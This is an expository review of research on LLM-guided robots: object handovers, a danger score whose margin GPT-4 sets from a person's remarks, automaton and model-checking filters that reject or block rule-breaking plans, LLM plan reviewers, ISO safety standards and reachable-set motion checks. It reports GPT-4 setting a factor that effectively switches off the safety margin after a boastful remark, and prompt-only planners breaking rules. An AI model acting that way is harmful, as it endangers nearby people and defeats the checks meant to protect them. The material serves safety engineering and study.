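In *LLM-Handover* (Tulbure, Zurbrügg and colleagues, 2025), a robot used what a person planned to do with an object to work out how to hold it during the handover. A person driving a screw needs the screwdriver's handle, but a person using the screwdriver as a hammer needs the shaft, so a rule that always offers the handle would be wrong.

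In a blind test, fourteen people compared this system with GraspGPT, an earlier method that doesn't consider what the person will do next. Twelve preferred the new system overall. When it handed them a screwdriver for driving screws, nobody had to change their grip before using it, compared with 36% with GraspGPT. When the new system handed over a mug, it pointed the handle at the person but held the mug upside down, and more people had to adjust their grip than with GraspGPT.

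Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues (2025), in *Intent-Handover*, separated feeling safe from feeling comfortable. Their robot listened to a request such as "I want to cut paper", chose the object, left free the part the person would need, and kept its gripper away from where it expected the person's hand to be. Thirty people tried the full system and three versions that lacked one or both of the last two features.

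When the robot no longer kept clear of the hand, perceived safety fell from 6.1 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, but comfort barely changed (5.6 versus 5.4). When it ignored which part the person needed, people rated its competence 5.0 instead of 5.8. With both features off, comfort fell to 4.8. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a comfortable handover needs both, but they don't report comfort for the version that ignored only the part the person needed, so the loss of that feature alone might explain the drop.

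These systems were faster than Text2Interaction, but they had less to work out because neither wrote preference functions. Tulbure and colleagues' system took 3 to 25 seconds to compute a handover. The wait didn't bother participants, but the researchers consider it impractical outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues' system took an average of 2.5 seconds to interpret a request and another 8.8 to carry it out. Both systems failed fairly often. Tulbure and colleagues' robot completed 83% of its test handovers, and Zhang and colleagues' robot got the whole process right in 73% of trials, partly because several objects on the table could suit the same request.

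People may also approve of how a robot behaves without trusting it. In *ExpressMM* (2026), a study of a mobile robot with an arm, participants found the robot's behaviour expressive and appropriate. But they gave mostly neutral ratings for comfort and safety, and had reservations about trusting it to hold objects safely.

### A remark that changes the safety margin

In the handover studies, what people said affected which object the robot brought and how it held it. Bastin, Hasegawa and colleagues, in *GPTAlly*, let people's words change how close the robot may come. Their robot arm stacks cubes across a table from a person, and continually calculates a danger score between 0 and 1:

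danger = S(g × m).

Here m combines the gripper's speed with its distance from the nearest part of the person's body, and S is a curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. GPT-4 sets the factor g, between 0 and 2, from what the person says about how they feel. The arm stops when the score exceeds 0.8, so it keeps a wider margin around a nervous person than around a confident one.

To test GPT-4's choices, the researchers asked 32 people to choose factors for the same 12 remarks. Bastin (2024), in the thesis *GPTAlly*, lists all of them, including these:

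| Remark | GPT-4 | People's average |
|---|---|---|
| "I feel very confident, give me everything you have" | 0.0 | 0.18 |
| "I feel confident around robots" | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| "I feel normal around robots" | 1.0 | 1.01 |
| "I am heartbroken" | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| "I am not confident around robots" | 1.2 | 1.40 |
| "I am very afraid of robots" | 1.5 | 1.56 |

The typical difference was only about 0.14, but the first row is worrying. GPT-4 chose a factor of 0 in response to a boastful remark, even though the person hadn't mentioned safety. Bastin reserves this value for people who want to switch off the robot's safety features. With g = 0, speed and distance don't affect the danger score until the gripper touches the person.

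Bastin finds that GPT-4 tends to be more careful than people when the speaker is confident. But it was less careful than people for most of the anxious speakers, whom the wider margin is meant to help, including the last two in the table.

The factor clearly changed what the robot did. In the easiest task, the gripper came within 24 centimetres of the person at a factor of 0.5, 40 centimetres at 1, and 45 centimetres at 1.5. The job took 50, 60 and 64 seconds respectively. When the robot had to put a cube in the person's hand, it succeeded only at 0.5 and stopped short at 1 and 1.5. Bastin regards this as appropriate for inexperienced users, but it also means that the robot can't hand anything to someone who feels "normal" around robots.

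It is less clear whether people liked the changes. The 32 participants filled in online forms and watched videos in which the same person demonstrated every interaction, and never worked beside the arm themselves. The 75th percentile of their satisfaction ratings was above neutral, which shows only that at least a quarter of the ratings were above neutral. Bastin and colleagues mistakenly report that at least 75% were.

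Users could also tell the arm what to do after it stopped, such as wait, withdraw or go for another cube. GPT-4 followed these instructions with about 80% accuracy on average, but accuracy was below 50% for a few of them. In a related test, 30 people rated different ways for the arm to withdraw and said what mattered to them. They cared more that the arm followed the command than that it always moved away from the person. They might have ranked these differently if the arm had been next to them.

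### Wishes without words

Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that Text2Interaction captures only what people say, although people communicate a lot without speaking. Participants in Tulbure and colleagues' study noticed a similar limitation. They found it unnatural when the robot ignored their hand as they reached for an object, and they wanted to receive different objects in different places.

Robots still respond poorly to such signals. In *HRIBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three learned robot controllers in simulation, scoring timing and safety as well as task completion. The best controller succeeded in 53% of trials when a simulated person showed it what to do, and in 50% when it had to work with the person. When the person interfered with the task, each controller succeeded in only 10%.

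Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Assist*, trained a vision-language-action model to help people assemble a radio. Nobody told the model what to do at each step, so it had to recognise from camera images when someone was ready for the next part. It computed its next movements in less than a tenth of a second. At first, the robot sometimes held out a tool before the person wanted it. The researchers fixed this either by having the robot execute only four movements before looking again, or by letting it execute twelve while extra software drew the arm back to a waiting position until the person was ready.

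Sixteen people, most with little experience of robots, tried both versions. Eleven preferred the one with twelve movements, which they described as smoother and faster. It finished sooner and needed fewer restarts, but it bumped into people's hands eight times, compared with once for the other version. In the interviews, nobody said the bumps made them uncomfortable, and the questionnaires showed no significant difference between the versions. With only 16 people, the preference could be due to chance, but a robot that learned from these choices alone would favour the version that bumped into people more often.

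## Checking the plan against the rules

A task plan can do what a person asks and still break one of their rules, so software has to test it before the robot moves. *SLoSa* (2026), a paper on training small language models to plan for robots, defines three properties that such a test can check. A plan is executable if each action is possible in the state where the robot would take it. An executable plan reaches its goal if the last state is what the person asked for, and it is safe if the whole sequence of states obeys the rules. For example, a plan that takes a shortcut through a forbidden room may reach its goal, but it is unsafe.

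Older planning programs search through possible states and drop any branch that breaks a rule. An LLM writes its plan as text and, as *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) points out, doesn't inherently simulate how each action changes the world. Researchers have tried four main ways to make LLM plans obey rules.

| Approach | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check each action | formulas and one proposed action | update an automaton and reject the action if it breaks a rule | an allowed action, or a reason for the rejection | a wrong formula, or a wrong prediction of what the action does |
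| Constrain generation | an instruction that contains the task and the rules | set the probability of forbidden steps to zero while the LLM writes | a plan that satisfies the formula | a wrong formula, or no way forward and no explanation |
| Verify a program | robot code and formulas | examine every possible run of the code | a proof or a counterexample | too many states to examine, or sensors that are wrong |
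| Ask a language model | a plan and a description of the task | look for missing, misplaced and unnecessary steps | a revised plan | an error that the model misses or adds |

### Rejecting an action and explaining why

Yang and colleagues designed the Safety Chip as an add-on for robots whose planner is an LLM. It joins all the rules with ∧ into one formula and builds an automaton from that formula. The LLM then proposes one action at a time, and the Safety Chip works out which propositions the action would make true or false. If the automaton could still reach an accepting state afterwards, the Safety Chip adds the action to the plan; otherwise, it rejects the action. RoboGuard and SafeGate also check plans against formal rules, but only once the whole plan is complete.

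If an action is rejected and the prompt stays the same, the LLM will probably propose that action again. The system therefore sends a second query with the rules in English, the rejected action and the propositions it would have changed, and asks why the action breaks a rule. The answer goes into the planner's prompt as an error message. A bad explanation can waste attempts, but it can't let a forbidden action through because only the automaton decides whether an action is allowed.

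In one run, a four-legged Spot robot had to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten rules. The prompt contained a five-action example plan for the same task, starting at the bedside table where the book was. The LLM began by copying the example, and the system rejected four of its proposals.

| Proposal | Rule it would break | What the plan did instead |
|---|---|---|
| walk to the bedside table | don't go there before going to the bookshelf | went to the bookshelf, then to the bedside table |
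| pick up the book | turn on the coffee machine before picking up the book | went to the coffee machine and touched it, came back for the book and put it on the shelf |
| stop | once the book is on the shelf, go to the television and put the mail on the office table | delivered the mail and went to the television |
| stop | after being in the hallway, go to the statue | went to the statue and stopped |

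The finished plan had 17 actions. Picking up the book too early would have permanently broken a rule. The rules about the television, the mail and the statue instead require something to happen later, so no single action can break them, but the robot can't stop until it has satisfied them.

The hallway does not appear in any of the planned actions, so the robot presumably passed through it on the way to something else. A check that only compared the names of the actions with the rules would have missed this. The check could still fail on the coffee machine rule, which requires the machine to be on, while the robot's action is to touch it. If the software counts every touch as turning the machine on, it will let the robot pick up the book even when the machine has stayed off. Yang and colleagues' guarantee depends on the software always having the right truth values and predicting the effects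 of actions correctly.

The system was tested on 20 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated household, with one to five rules per task. GPT-4 wrote the plans. Each prompt included the right sequence of actions for the task without the rules, so the hard part was obeying the rules. One set of tests had only rules about visiting four rooms, while the other also had rules about objects, with about 105 to choose from. A run counted as safe if the robot never broke a rule, whether or not it finished the task.

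| System | Rooms: finished | Rooms: safe | Objects: finished | Objects: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Rules in the prompt, in experts' wording | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip with expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Clearer wording barely reduced violations when the rules were only in the prompt, so ambiguous English can't explain most of them. GPT-4 didn't keep track of the rules while it planned.

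The 100% safety rate is not very surprising, because the system blocked every action that led to a state the automaton forbids, and the researchers counted a run as unsafe if it entered such a state. The system also took its truth values straight from the simulator. The more informative result is that GPT-4 still finished 98% of the tasks under these restrictions.

Without the experts, wrong formulas allowed some violations and made some tasks impossible to finish. One of the worked examples in the translation prompt is wrong. Its English sentence forbids going to B before picking up A, but its formula forbids picking up A before going to B.

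On the Spot robot, with up to ten rules per task, Yang and colleagues again report 100% safety, compared with 34% for rules in the prompt and 55% for Code as Policies, which has an LLM write a program for the whole task. When there were more than five rules, no run with the rules in the prompt was safe. The experiment was small, with two tasks and two runs of each. The researchers also assumed that the checked formulas were right and that nothing mechanical would fail.

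### How newer models handle rules

The GPT-4 in these tests dates from 2023, and language models have since become much better at planning. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with conventional planning programs on 360 new tasks based on an international planning competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, the best conventional program solved 234, and GPT-5 did about as well as the conventional programs.

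In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), Huang, Mohan and colleagues added a one-sentence rule to familiar planning problems, which roughly halved the performance of four reasoning models. Performance fell both when the models wrote the plan themselves and when they translated the problem for a conventional planner.

*LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5, o3 and other models did worse as the number of rules grew. In one of its problems, an agent in a small grid of rooms has to reach a red ball. This takes four actions without rules, but 14 if the agent must never unlock the green door and must also make sure a purple box ends up in another room. o3 tried to pick up the box without facing it, which isn't possible in that world, and DeepSeek R1 never took the box to the right room. *SPOC* (2026) also found trouble with explicit rules,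 with o4-mini scoring only 28% for plans that kept to the safety constraints.

Newer models probably break fewer rules than these. But a planner that obeys every rule in 99% of its plans, and makes 20 plans a day, would still break a rule about every five days. Checking a plan with an automaton takes far less time than generating it, so the check is worthwhile even for a planner that rarely breaks a rule.

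### Blocking forbidden steps while the model writes

The Safety Chip may need several attempts at a single step, each requiring more queries to the LLM. *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues) instead prevents the planner from choosing a forbidden step.

The system takes the task and the rules from one instruction and first turns them into a formula. An LLM explains and paraphrases the instruction 20 times, and a translation model writes ten formulas for each paraphrase. The software then groups the 200 formulas by meaning and uses one from the largest group.

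Voting raised accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% on instructions for a drone and from 87.4% to 95.2% on instructions for a robot arm. The researchers argue that voting gives high confidence as long as the model is right more than half the time, which would follow if its errors were independent. But with independent errors, 200 votes at 88% accuracy would almost never produce a wrong majority. The remaining errors must come from instructions that the model repeatedly misreads in the same way, which more votes wouldn't fix.

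A second model writes the plan, and an automaton checks each step before it becomes final. Suppose the drone must not visit A before B, and the model gives A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04. Going to A would permanently break the rule, so the system sets A's probability to zero and divides the others by the remaining 0.25. B rises to 0.76 and D to 0.16, and the model picks again.

This requires access to the model's probabilities, which is easy with a downloadable model such as Llama 2, which the researchers used. The method is fast because it needs no explanation from an LLM. However, the model gets no information about what was wrong with A, so it may then write a clumsy plan that obeys the rules. To reduce this problem, the researchers trained the planner on the fastest plans that obeyed the rules in simulation. Without this training, the drone's safe flights took 968 time steps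 on average instead of 582.

In one example from the SELP paper, GPT-4 planned a drone's route through eight rooms and broke both rules about the order of visits. The drone was not allowed to enter the black room before the orange one, and after the green room it could visit the purple room or the blue room but not both. SELP's plan visited the purple room before the green one, so only the blue room of the two was left for afterwards.

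The researchers tested the drone and the arm on 500 tasks each, with one to five rules. In these tests, a plan counted as safe only if it satisfied the whole instruction, including the task, so a robot that did nothing would fail.

| System | Drone: safe | Drone: planning time | Arm: safe | Arm: planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 37.6% | 2.2 s | 30.8% | 4.1 s |
| Safety Chip | 84.4% | 28.1 s | 73.2% | 52.3 s |
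| Exhaustive search | 84.6% | 140.7 s | 74.0% | 138.5 s |
| SELP without blocking | 80.8% | 2.9 s | 69.6% | 3.5 s |
| SELP | 95.2% | 6.4 s | 93.6% | 7.6 s |

Blocking added 14 percentage points for the drone and 24 for the arm. Much of the rest came from training. Llama 2 without training or blocking produced safe plans for only 5.2% of the drone tasks. The Safety Chip used GPT-4 without special training, so comparing it with SELP reflects differences in training as well as the difference between explaining why a step is wrong and blocking it. When the researchers trained the planner on one robot and tested it on the other, SELP's safety rate was about 87% for both.

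### Examining every run of a program

An LLM can also write a program for the robot instead of a list of steps. A program can branch and repeat, so it stands for many possible plans, and a few test runs may never reach the dangerous one. Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, check all of them at once:

1. The LLM writes a program from a list of functions, some of which read sensors while others make the robot act.
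2. Fixed conversion rules turn each "if", each loop and each function call into states and transitions of an automaton.
3. The software combines this automaton with a model of the surroundings in which any sensor reading can change at any moment.
4. A model checker, which is a program that examines every possible run, either confirms that the rules hold or returns a run that breaks one.

They tried this on a small outdoor robot that had to turn right at an intersection. The rule was

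G (pedestrian → X ¬drive),

where X means "in the next step". If the robot sees a pedestrian, it mustn't drive in the step that follows. GPT-4o-mini wrote a program that stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without looking again. The model checker returned a run in which another pedestrian arrives after the stop. A second program passed.

In another test, an indoor robot had to fetch a backpack from a lounge and was allowed to ask for help only if both a person and the backpack were there. One program broke this rule in only one case, which a human tester could easily have missed. If someone said no and took the backpack away, the robot asked the next person without checking whether the backpack was still there.

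Letting every reading change at any moment covers events that nobody thought of, but it can also make the checker reject a program because of something that never happens in practice. It also takes a lot of computation, because each new yes-or-no reading doubles the number of combinations, and twenty readings give more than a million. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no study that had used model checking on realistic tasks with hundreds of actions.

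The proof also depends on the conversion from program to automaton. Fixed rules convert the code they cover reliably but can't handle other code. An LLM could write the formal model more flexibly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that, in a case study, GPT-5 usually got the syntax of such models right, but that it remains unclear how often the models mean the same as the plan.

To avoid checking one enormous program, Yang, Ward and colleagues check small ones and then join them, such as "go straight" followed by "turn left". They offer a proof that the result is safe under two assumptions:

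- Each program obeys the rule on its own.
- The join is harmless. If the robot hasn't broken the rule so far, then the last snapshot of one program followed by the first snapshot of the next doesn't break it either.

The proof splits a joined run into the part before the join, the join, and the part after. None of these breaks the rule, so the researchers conclude that the whole run doesn't break it either.

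That conclusion doesn't hold for every rule. For example, a kitchen robot might have a rule that it must never touch the salad after touching raw chicken, written G (chicken → G ¬salad). One program takes chicken from the fridge and puts it in the oven. Another drives to the counter and picks up the salad. Each program obeys the rule on its own, and driving from the oven to the counter is harmless. But if the robot runs the first program and then the second, it touches the salad after the chicken and breaks the rule.

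Checking each program and the join between them is enough for the rules in the paper, such as the one about pedestrians, because they cover at most one step ahead. Any violation would appear within two neighbouring snapshots, and every such pair lies in one program, in the other or at the join. A rule that depends on what happened several steps earlier can't be checked in the second program as if nothing had happened before it. The software would have to carry the automaton's state over from one program to the next, which would lose some of the savings from checking them separately.

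The researchers also used programs that passed the check to train GPT-4o-mini. After the model trained on 100 examples for less than five minutes, nearly all of its programs for the outdoor robot obeyed the rules, though putting a worked example in the prompt worked about as well. On two other robots, the chance of obeying a rule rose by 30% on average. The check covered only the safety rules, so a program that passed it could still fail to do the task.

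Other systems check programs for other faults. In *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (Chen, 2025), a compiler returns errors to the LLM until the program passes. *RoboCritics* (2026) checks the movements a program produces for problems such as places where two parts of the arm could pinch someone, and lets the user approve the corrections.

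### Asking a language model to judge the plan

Some mistakes in a plan break no written rule, and *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses a language model to look for them. In the paper's example, a robot making tea plans to check the timer, heat water, prepare a cup, pour tea, add sugar, stir, pour tea again, and serve. The plan never adds any tea, and it pours twice. The corrected plan adds a tea bag, pours the hot water once, and then continues with the sugar.

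The system goes through the plan one action at a time, showing the model each action with up to five actions on either side. The model can keep the action, move it, remove it or add a missing step before it. The system repeats this pass until the plan stops changing.

It also translates the task into LTL. For the short instruction "Heat water, add tea, serve", the formula is

F heat_water ∧ F add_tea ∧ F serve.

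This says only that each step eventually happens. A robot that serves an empty cup, adds tea to it and then heats the water satisfies the formula. To require the right order, it would have to be

F (heat_water ∧ F (add_tea ∧ F serve)).

Even the better formula wouldn't guarantee the order here, because the system never tests the plan against it. The system uses an automaton only to check the formula's syntax, then passes the formula's propositions to the language model as context, where they serve as little more than keywords.

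Grigorev and colleagues started with plans written by a small Llama model and compared them with reference plans. With Claude as the judge, order errors fell from 16.48 to 9.47 per plan. Without the LTL translation, they fell to 9.80, so nearly all of the improvement came from the language model.

The improvement is hard to interpret. An order error is any position where the plan differs from one particular reference plan, so a good alternative order counts as wrong, and one missing step at the start can put every later step in the wrong position. The measure also favors short plans, because positions after the plan ends don't count, so an empty plan has no order errors. The number of actions in the reference plan that were missing from the generated plan barely changed, from 10.28 to 10.17 per plan.

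A language model's approval of a plan is much weaker than a proof, because the model may have overlooked a violation. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study in which language models reviewed plans and found up to 90% of the errors, without false alarms. It also warns that a model can justify its own unsafe plan when reviewing it.

*Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) describes SAFER, a system in which one LLM plans for a team of robots and another reviews the plan. The reviewer looks for hazards, such as a drone landing on a counter where an arm is still working, and sends its comments back to the planner. A third LLM then counts the final plan's violations of 15 criteria.

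On 40 simulated tasks with GPT-4o, SAFER reduced the average number of violations per task from about 35 to 18. With SAFER and DeepSeek R1, the average was about 8, but the researchers didn't test that model without SAFER, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the safety review and how much from the better planner.

The remaining 18 violations are a lot for plans that averaged 15 steps. Because the judge was a language model, we can't tell from the counts whether the plans were still very unsafe or the judge included many trivial problems. Besides reviewing plans, SAFER turns some of the safety model's advice, such as staying away from people, into limits that the controller enforces.

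It makes sense to use both kinds of check, with the formal one last. A language model can suggest the tea bag, but a system that moves and adds steps can also make a plan that obeyed the rules break them.

### When the rules and the task conflict

Sometimes no plan can both complete the task and follow the rules. In one of Huang and colleagues' problems, a red block stands on a blue one, and the robot has to reverse them. The added rule forbids any stack of more than one block, so the task is impossible.

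If the rules contradict the task, the robot should refuse, preferably before it starts. Yang and colleagues ran three tests of this kind. With the Safety Chip, the robot aborted without entering a forbidden state. The two systems that had the rules only in their prompts attempted the task anyway and broke the rules.

Refusing to continue halfway through a plan can be too late to avoid breaking a rule. Once Spot has put the book on the shelf, it has to put the mail on the office table. If there is no mail, it can't carry on, and stopping would break the rule. The automaton doesn't reveal this problem because it contains only the rules. It has a path to an accepting state in which the mail reaches the table, whether or not the building contains any mail.

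A series of rejected proposals doesn't prove that a task is impossible. The LLM may have missed a valid plan, as o3 did with the red ball, where the agent could get around the locked green door by going through two other doors. An exhaustive search can determine whether a valid plan exists, but it may take too long. In the tests of SELP, the exhaustive search had 300 seconds per task and ran out of time on some tasks.

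It is therefore usually worth trying to repair the plan before refusing, as SafeGate does. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) uses a validator that simulates the plan and identifies the first action that can't work and its unmet precondition. An LLM edits the plan, the validator tests it again, and the system favours candidates that get furthest before failing.

With Qwen3-32B, a model that runs on local computers, EvoPlan solved 98.5% of 134 simulated household tasks. GPT-4o solved 21% when it planned without a validator. In a related test where the robot had full information, a conventional planner solved every task when the goal and the robot's actions used the same words. But when the words differed, such as "heated" in the goal and "hot" in the actions, the planner solved only 44% of the household tasks, while EvoPlan still solved 98.5%.

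The feedback seems to matter more than searching among many candidate plans. On a set of puzzles with misleading names, a simpler version that repeatedly repaired a single plan solved 88%, compared with 82% and 74% for the full search. The full search found shorter plans, however.

The validator checks whether the robot can carry out the plan, but not whether people will be safe. To check safety, EvoPlan tests the path for each action against a separate rule about speed and distance, learned from recordings of acceptable driving. If a path breaks this rule, the system keeps the earlier steps and replans the rest from the new situation.

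That works only when there is time to plan. In a simulated factory with 9 to 15 pedestrians, the robot completed four of five missions without a collision. In the fifth, the software couldn't find an acceptable new plan around the crowd in the time allowed, and the robot hit someone. On a real robot, repairing a plan took a median of 18 seconds, so a simpler program reacted to people who came too close, typically within a quarter of a second.

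Other researchers use feedback from a verifier during training, so that fewer plans need repair. *SafeGen-LLM* rewards a model for plans that pass, to try to produce a planner that also obeys rules in situations it hasn't trained on. *LAD-VF* (2025) improves the prompts rather than the model. The error it tries to reduce is the share of rules that a plan breaks, so a plan that breaks three rules out of 15 has an error of 0.2.

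Counting broken rules would be a poor way to decide which rule to break. Suppose a robot has to bring someone medicine at night and every route breaks a rule. One route goes through a bedroom where a child is asleep, which breaks one rule, and the other crosses a clean carpet and uses the lift, which breaks two. The bedroom route has the lower count, though most parents would probably prefer the other one.

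A planner can avoid this if somebody ranks the rules. The planner then compares two plans on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only if the plans tie. With this ranking, the robot crosses the carpet no matter how many minor rules that breaks.

A rule that a robot may break is a preference, however strong, and not a constraint. That can be acceptable for a rule about keeping off the carpet, but not for one about keeping a blade away from people. People therefore need to say in advance which rules the robot may break. If they leave that decision to an LLM while it plans, it may put the task first, as the prompt-only systems did in Yang and colleagues' tests.

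## Checking the motion itself

An approved plan contains no path, so the tip of the screwdriver could still pass close to the person's face on the way to their hand. The person can also lean in half a second after the check and block a path that had been clear. Most plans also don't specify how fast the arm moves, which determines how much room it needs to stop.

A check on motion therefore works with distances and times, and it has to run again and again while the arm moves.

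### Keeping away or touching gently

Standards for industrial robots describe two main ways for a person to share a space with an arm that moves by itself. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot keeps a minimum distance that grows with its speed, and stops if the person comes closer. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch the person, but the force and pressure must stay below limits that depend on which part of the body it touches.

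ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, gives the minimum distance as

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

- S_h is how far the person can move before the robot has stopped. It equals v_h (T_r + T_s), where v_h is the person's speed, T_r the robot's reaction time and T_s its braking time.
- S_r is how far the robot moves during its reaction time, before it starts to brake.
- S_s is how far the robot moves while braking.
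- C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk, straight towards the robot.

With power and force limiting, the tool matters as much as the arm. A person would hardly mind ten newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, from a padded gripper. Applied through a screwdriver tip of one square millimetre, the same force produces as much pressure as a thousand newtons on a square centimetre.

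### Which standards apply

ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot itself. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the complete application, including the gripper and the layout of the workplace. The new Part 1 avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that is harmless with an empty gripper may be dangerous when it holds a sharp tool such as the screwdriver.

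The 2025 editions of ISO 10218 absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, mainly into Part 2. ANSI, the American standards body, still includes the specification in its package *ISO/TS 15066 / ISO 10218-1 / ISO 10218-2*, and Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the specification will eventually become a separate standard. The same article says Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition.

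ISO 10218 is written for workplaces with working adults and no members of the public, so it doesn't cover a robot that hands someone a screwdriver at home. The standard for that is ISO 13482, published in 2014. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. The draft covers robots for personal and commercial use and includes conditions for physical contact with people.

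Part 1 of ISO 10218 has no clause on AI or language models. Both parts have a clause on setting the parameters of safety functions, and the final draft of Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2024), has another on verifying these settings. A speed limit set by a language model would presumably have to meet the same requirements as one set by an engineer. Meeting them is manageable if the model picks from a few settings that an engineer has already verified, but much harder if it can write any number.

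### A short move with a stop attached

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich, where Thumm also works, has developed a check based on reachable sets. It doesn't need to guess what the person will do, because it allows for everything the person could do. The check repeats these steps many times a second:

1. Measure where the person's head, hands and other body parts are.
2. Compute each body part's reachable set for the next fraction of a second, using a maximum speed and allowing for measurement errors.
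3. Take the next short stretch of the arm's path and attach a stopping manoeuvre to its end.
4. Compute all the space the arm could occupy during the stretch and the stop.
5. If the arm and the person can't be in the same place at the same time, run the stretch. Otherwise, run the stopping manoeuvre attached to the last stretch that passed.

Suppose the gripper moves straight towards a person's hand at 1.6 metres per second, and the hand could move just as fast. Each stretch of motion lasts 0.05 seconds, and stopping takes another 0.1 seconds over 8 centimetres. In those 0.15 seconds, the hand could move 24 centimetres and the gripper would move 16 centimetres, half of it while braking. The stretch passes only if the gap exceeds 40 centimetres plus allowances for measurement errors.

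If the gap is 45 centimetres, the arm runs the stretch. The gripper is now 8 centimetres closer, so if the hand hasn't moved, the gap is 37 centimetres and the next stretch fails the check. The arm then runs the stopping motion it already has and comes to rest 29 centimetres from where the hand was. Even if the person lunges at the gripper while it brakes, the hand covers at most 16 of those 29 centimetres.

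The arm starts at rest and never begins a stretch of motion without a verified stop at the end, so it always has a safe way to stop. This holds no matter who or what chose the path. Even if an LLM proposed a terrible motion, the arm would stop before it reached a person, as long as the sensors detect the person and nobody moves faster than the assumed maximum. The person can still walk into the arm once it has stopped.

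The drawback is that the arm responds to a person standing still 37 centimetres away just as it would to someone about to lunge, so it could spend a lot of time waiting in a small workshop.

### Three controllers and their settings

A handover may require contact, so Thumm and colleagues use two controllers in addition to the one that stops the arm before contact. One allows contact at low speed, and the other keeps the force between the gripper and the person low by making the arm give way when pushed.

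Three of the five controller presets are for people with different amounts of experience. The table shows the values in these three presets and the resulting stopping times and distances. A radian is about 57 degrees.

| | Beginner | Intermediate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed of a joint | 0.25 rad/s | 0.4 rad/s | 2.0 rad/s |
| Strongest braking | 2 rad/s² | 5 rad/s² | 20 rad/s² |
| Top speed on contact | 0.05 m/s | 0.15 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
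| Time to stop | 0.125 s | 0.08 s | 0.1 s |
| Angle covered while stopping | 0.016 rad | 0.016 rad | 0.1 rad |
| Distance covered, 0.8 m from the joint | 1.3 cm | 1.3 cm | 8 cm |

A joint that turns at speed v and brakes at rate a takes v/a seconds to stop and turns through an angle of v²/(2a) while stopping. With the expert settings, the joint takes 2.0/20 = 0.1 seconds and turns through 2.0²/(2 × 20) = 0.1 radians. A point 0.8 metres from the joint travels 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 metres in that time. With the beginner settings, the joint takes 0.25/2 = 0.125 seconds and turns through about 0.016 radians.

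These figures assume that only one joint moves and that it can brake at full strength immediately. The real controller also limits jerk, which is how quickly the braking builds up. With the expert limit of 400 rad/s³, the stop would take 0.15 seconds, and the point would travel 12 centimetres.

The beginner settings make the arm slow, but they have the longest stopping time of the three sets. The benefit to the person is that the arm barely moves while it stops.

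Slowing down also does less for the minimum distance than one might expect. Take a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second, and a gripper 0.8 metres from the joint. Leaving out C and the measurement errors, the formula gives

- expert: 32 cm for the person, 16 cm for the robot's reaction and 8 cm for braking, or 56 cm in total;
- beginner: 36 cm for the person, 2 cm for the robot's reaction and 1.3 cm for braking, or about 39 cm in total.

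With the beginner settings, the gripper moves at one eighth of the speed, but the distance it must keep from the person shrinks by less than a third because most of that distance allows for the person's own movement. A robot therefore has to stay well away from anyone who might lunge suddenly, even when it moves slowly.

Speed matters more when contact is allowed. The expert settings permit contact at 0.2 metres per second and the beginner settings at 0.05. The same arm has 16 times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed. Both limits are the same for the screwdriver's handle and its tip, so a speed that is fine for a rounded gripper might be too fast for the tip.

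Thumm and colleagues prepared the sets of numbers to simplify the LLM's choice. The sets also limit the effect of a misunderstanding, because the LLM can't permit contact at two metres per second if no set contains that value. GPT-4 had more freedom in GPTAlly, where it effectively switched off the safety margin after a boast. An engineer can test five sets in a workshop before anyone uses the robot, but can't test every number a model might write.

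A verified set of controller settings can still be the wrong choice. If someone asks the robot never to touch them and the LLM picks the contact controller with expert settings, the arm breaks that person's rule even though it stays within its limits. For such a request, the software should offer the LLM only the controller that stops before contact.

### Rules that arrive while the robot is driving

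A robot that only avoids collisions may drive across a clean rug or through a puddle of coffee. To prevent this, researchers have built safety filters that enforce rules given in words. The robot's planner chooses each movement, and the filter changes a movement only if it would lead to a violation.

Feng, Zhang and Bansal built such a filter for mobile robots in *From Words to Safety* (2025). When someone gives a rule, GPT-4o fills in a form with five fields: the kind of rule, the object, the distance to keep, the maximum speed and the maximum turning speed. "Keep 0.25 m away from cars" states the object and the distance. For "be extra careful near stairs", GPT-4o has to interpret "careful", for example as keeping away from the stairs or moving slowly near them. Image-recognition software then finds the object in the camera images and marks it on the robot's map.

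The filter gives every possible future a margin, which is positive while the robot obeys all the rules and negative when it breaks one. It then computes a safety score:

V = max over command sequences of (min over time of the margin).

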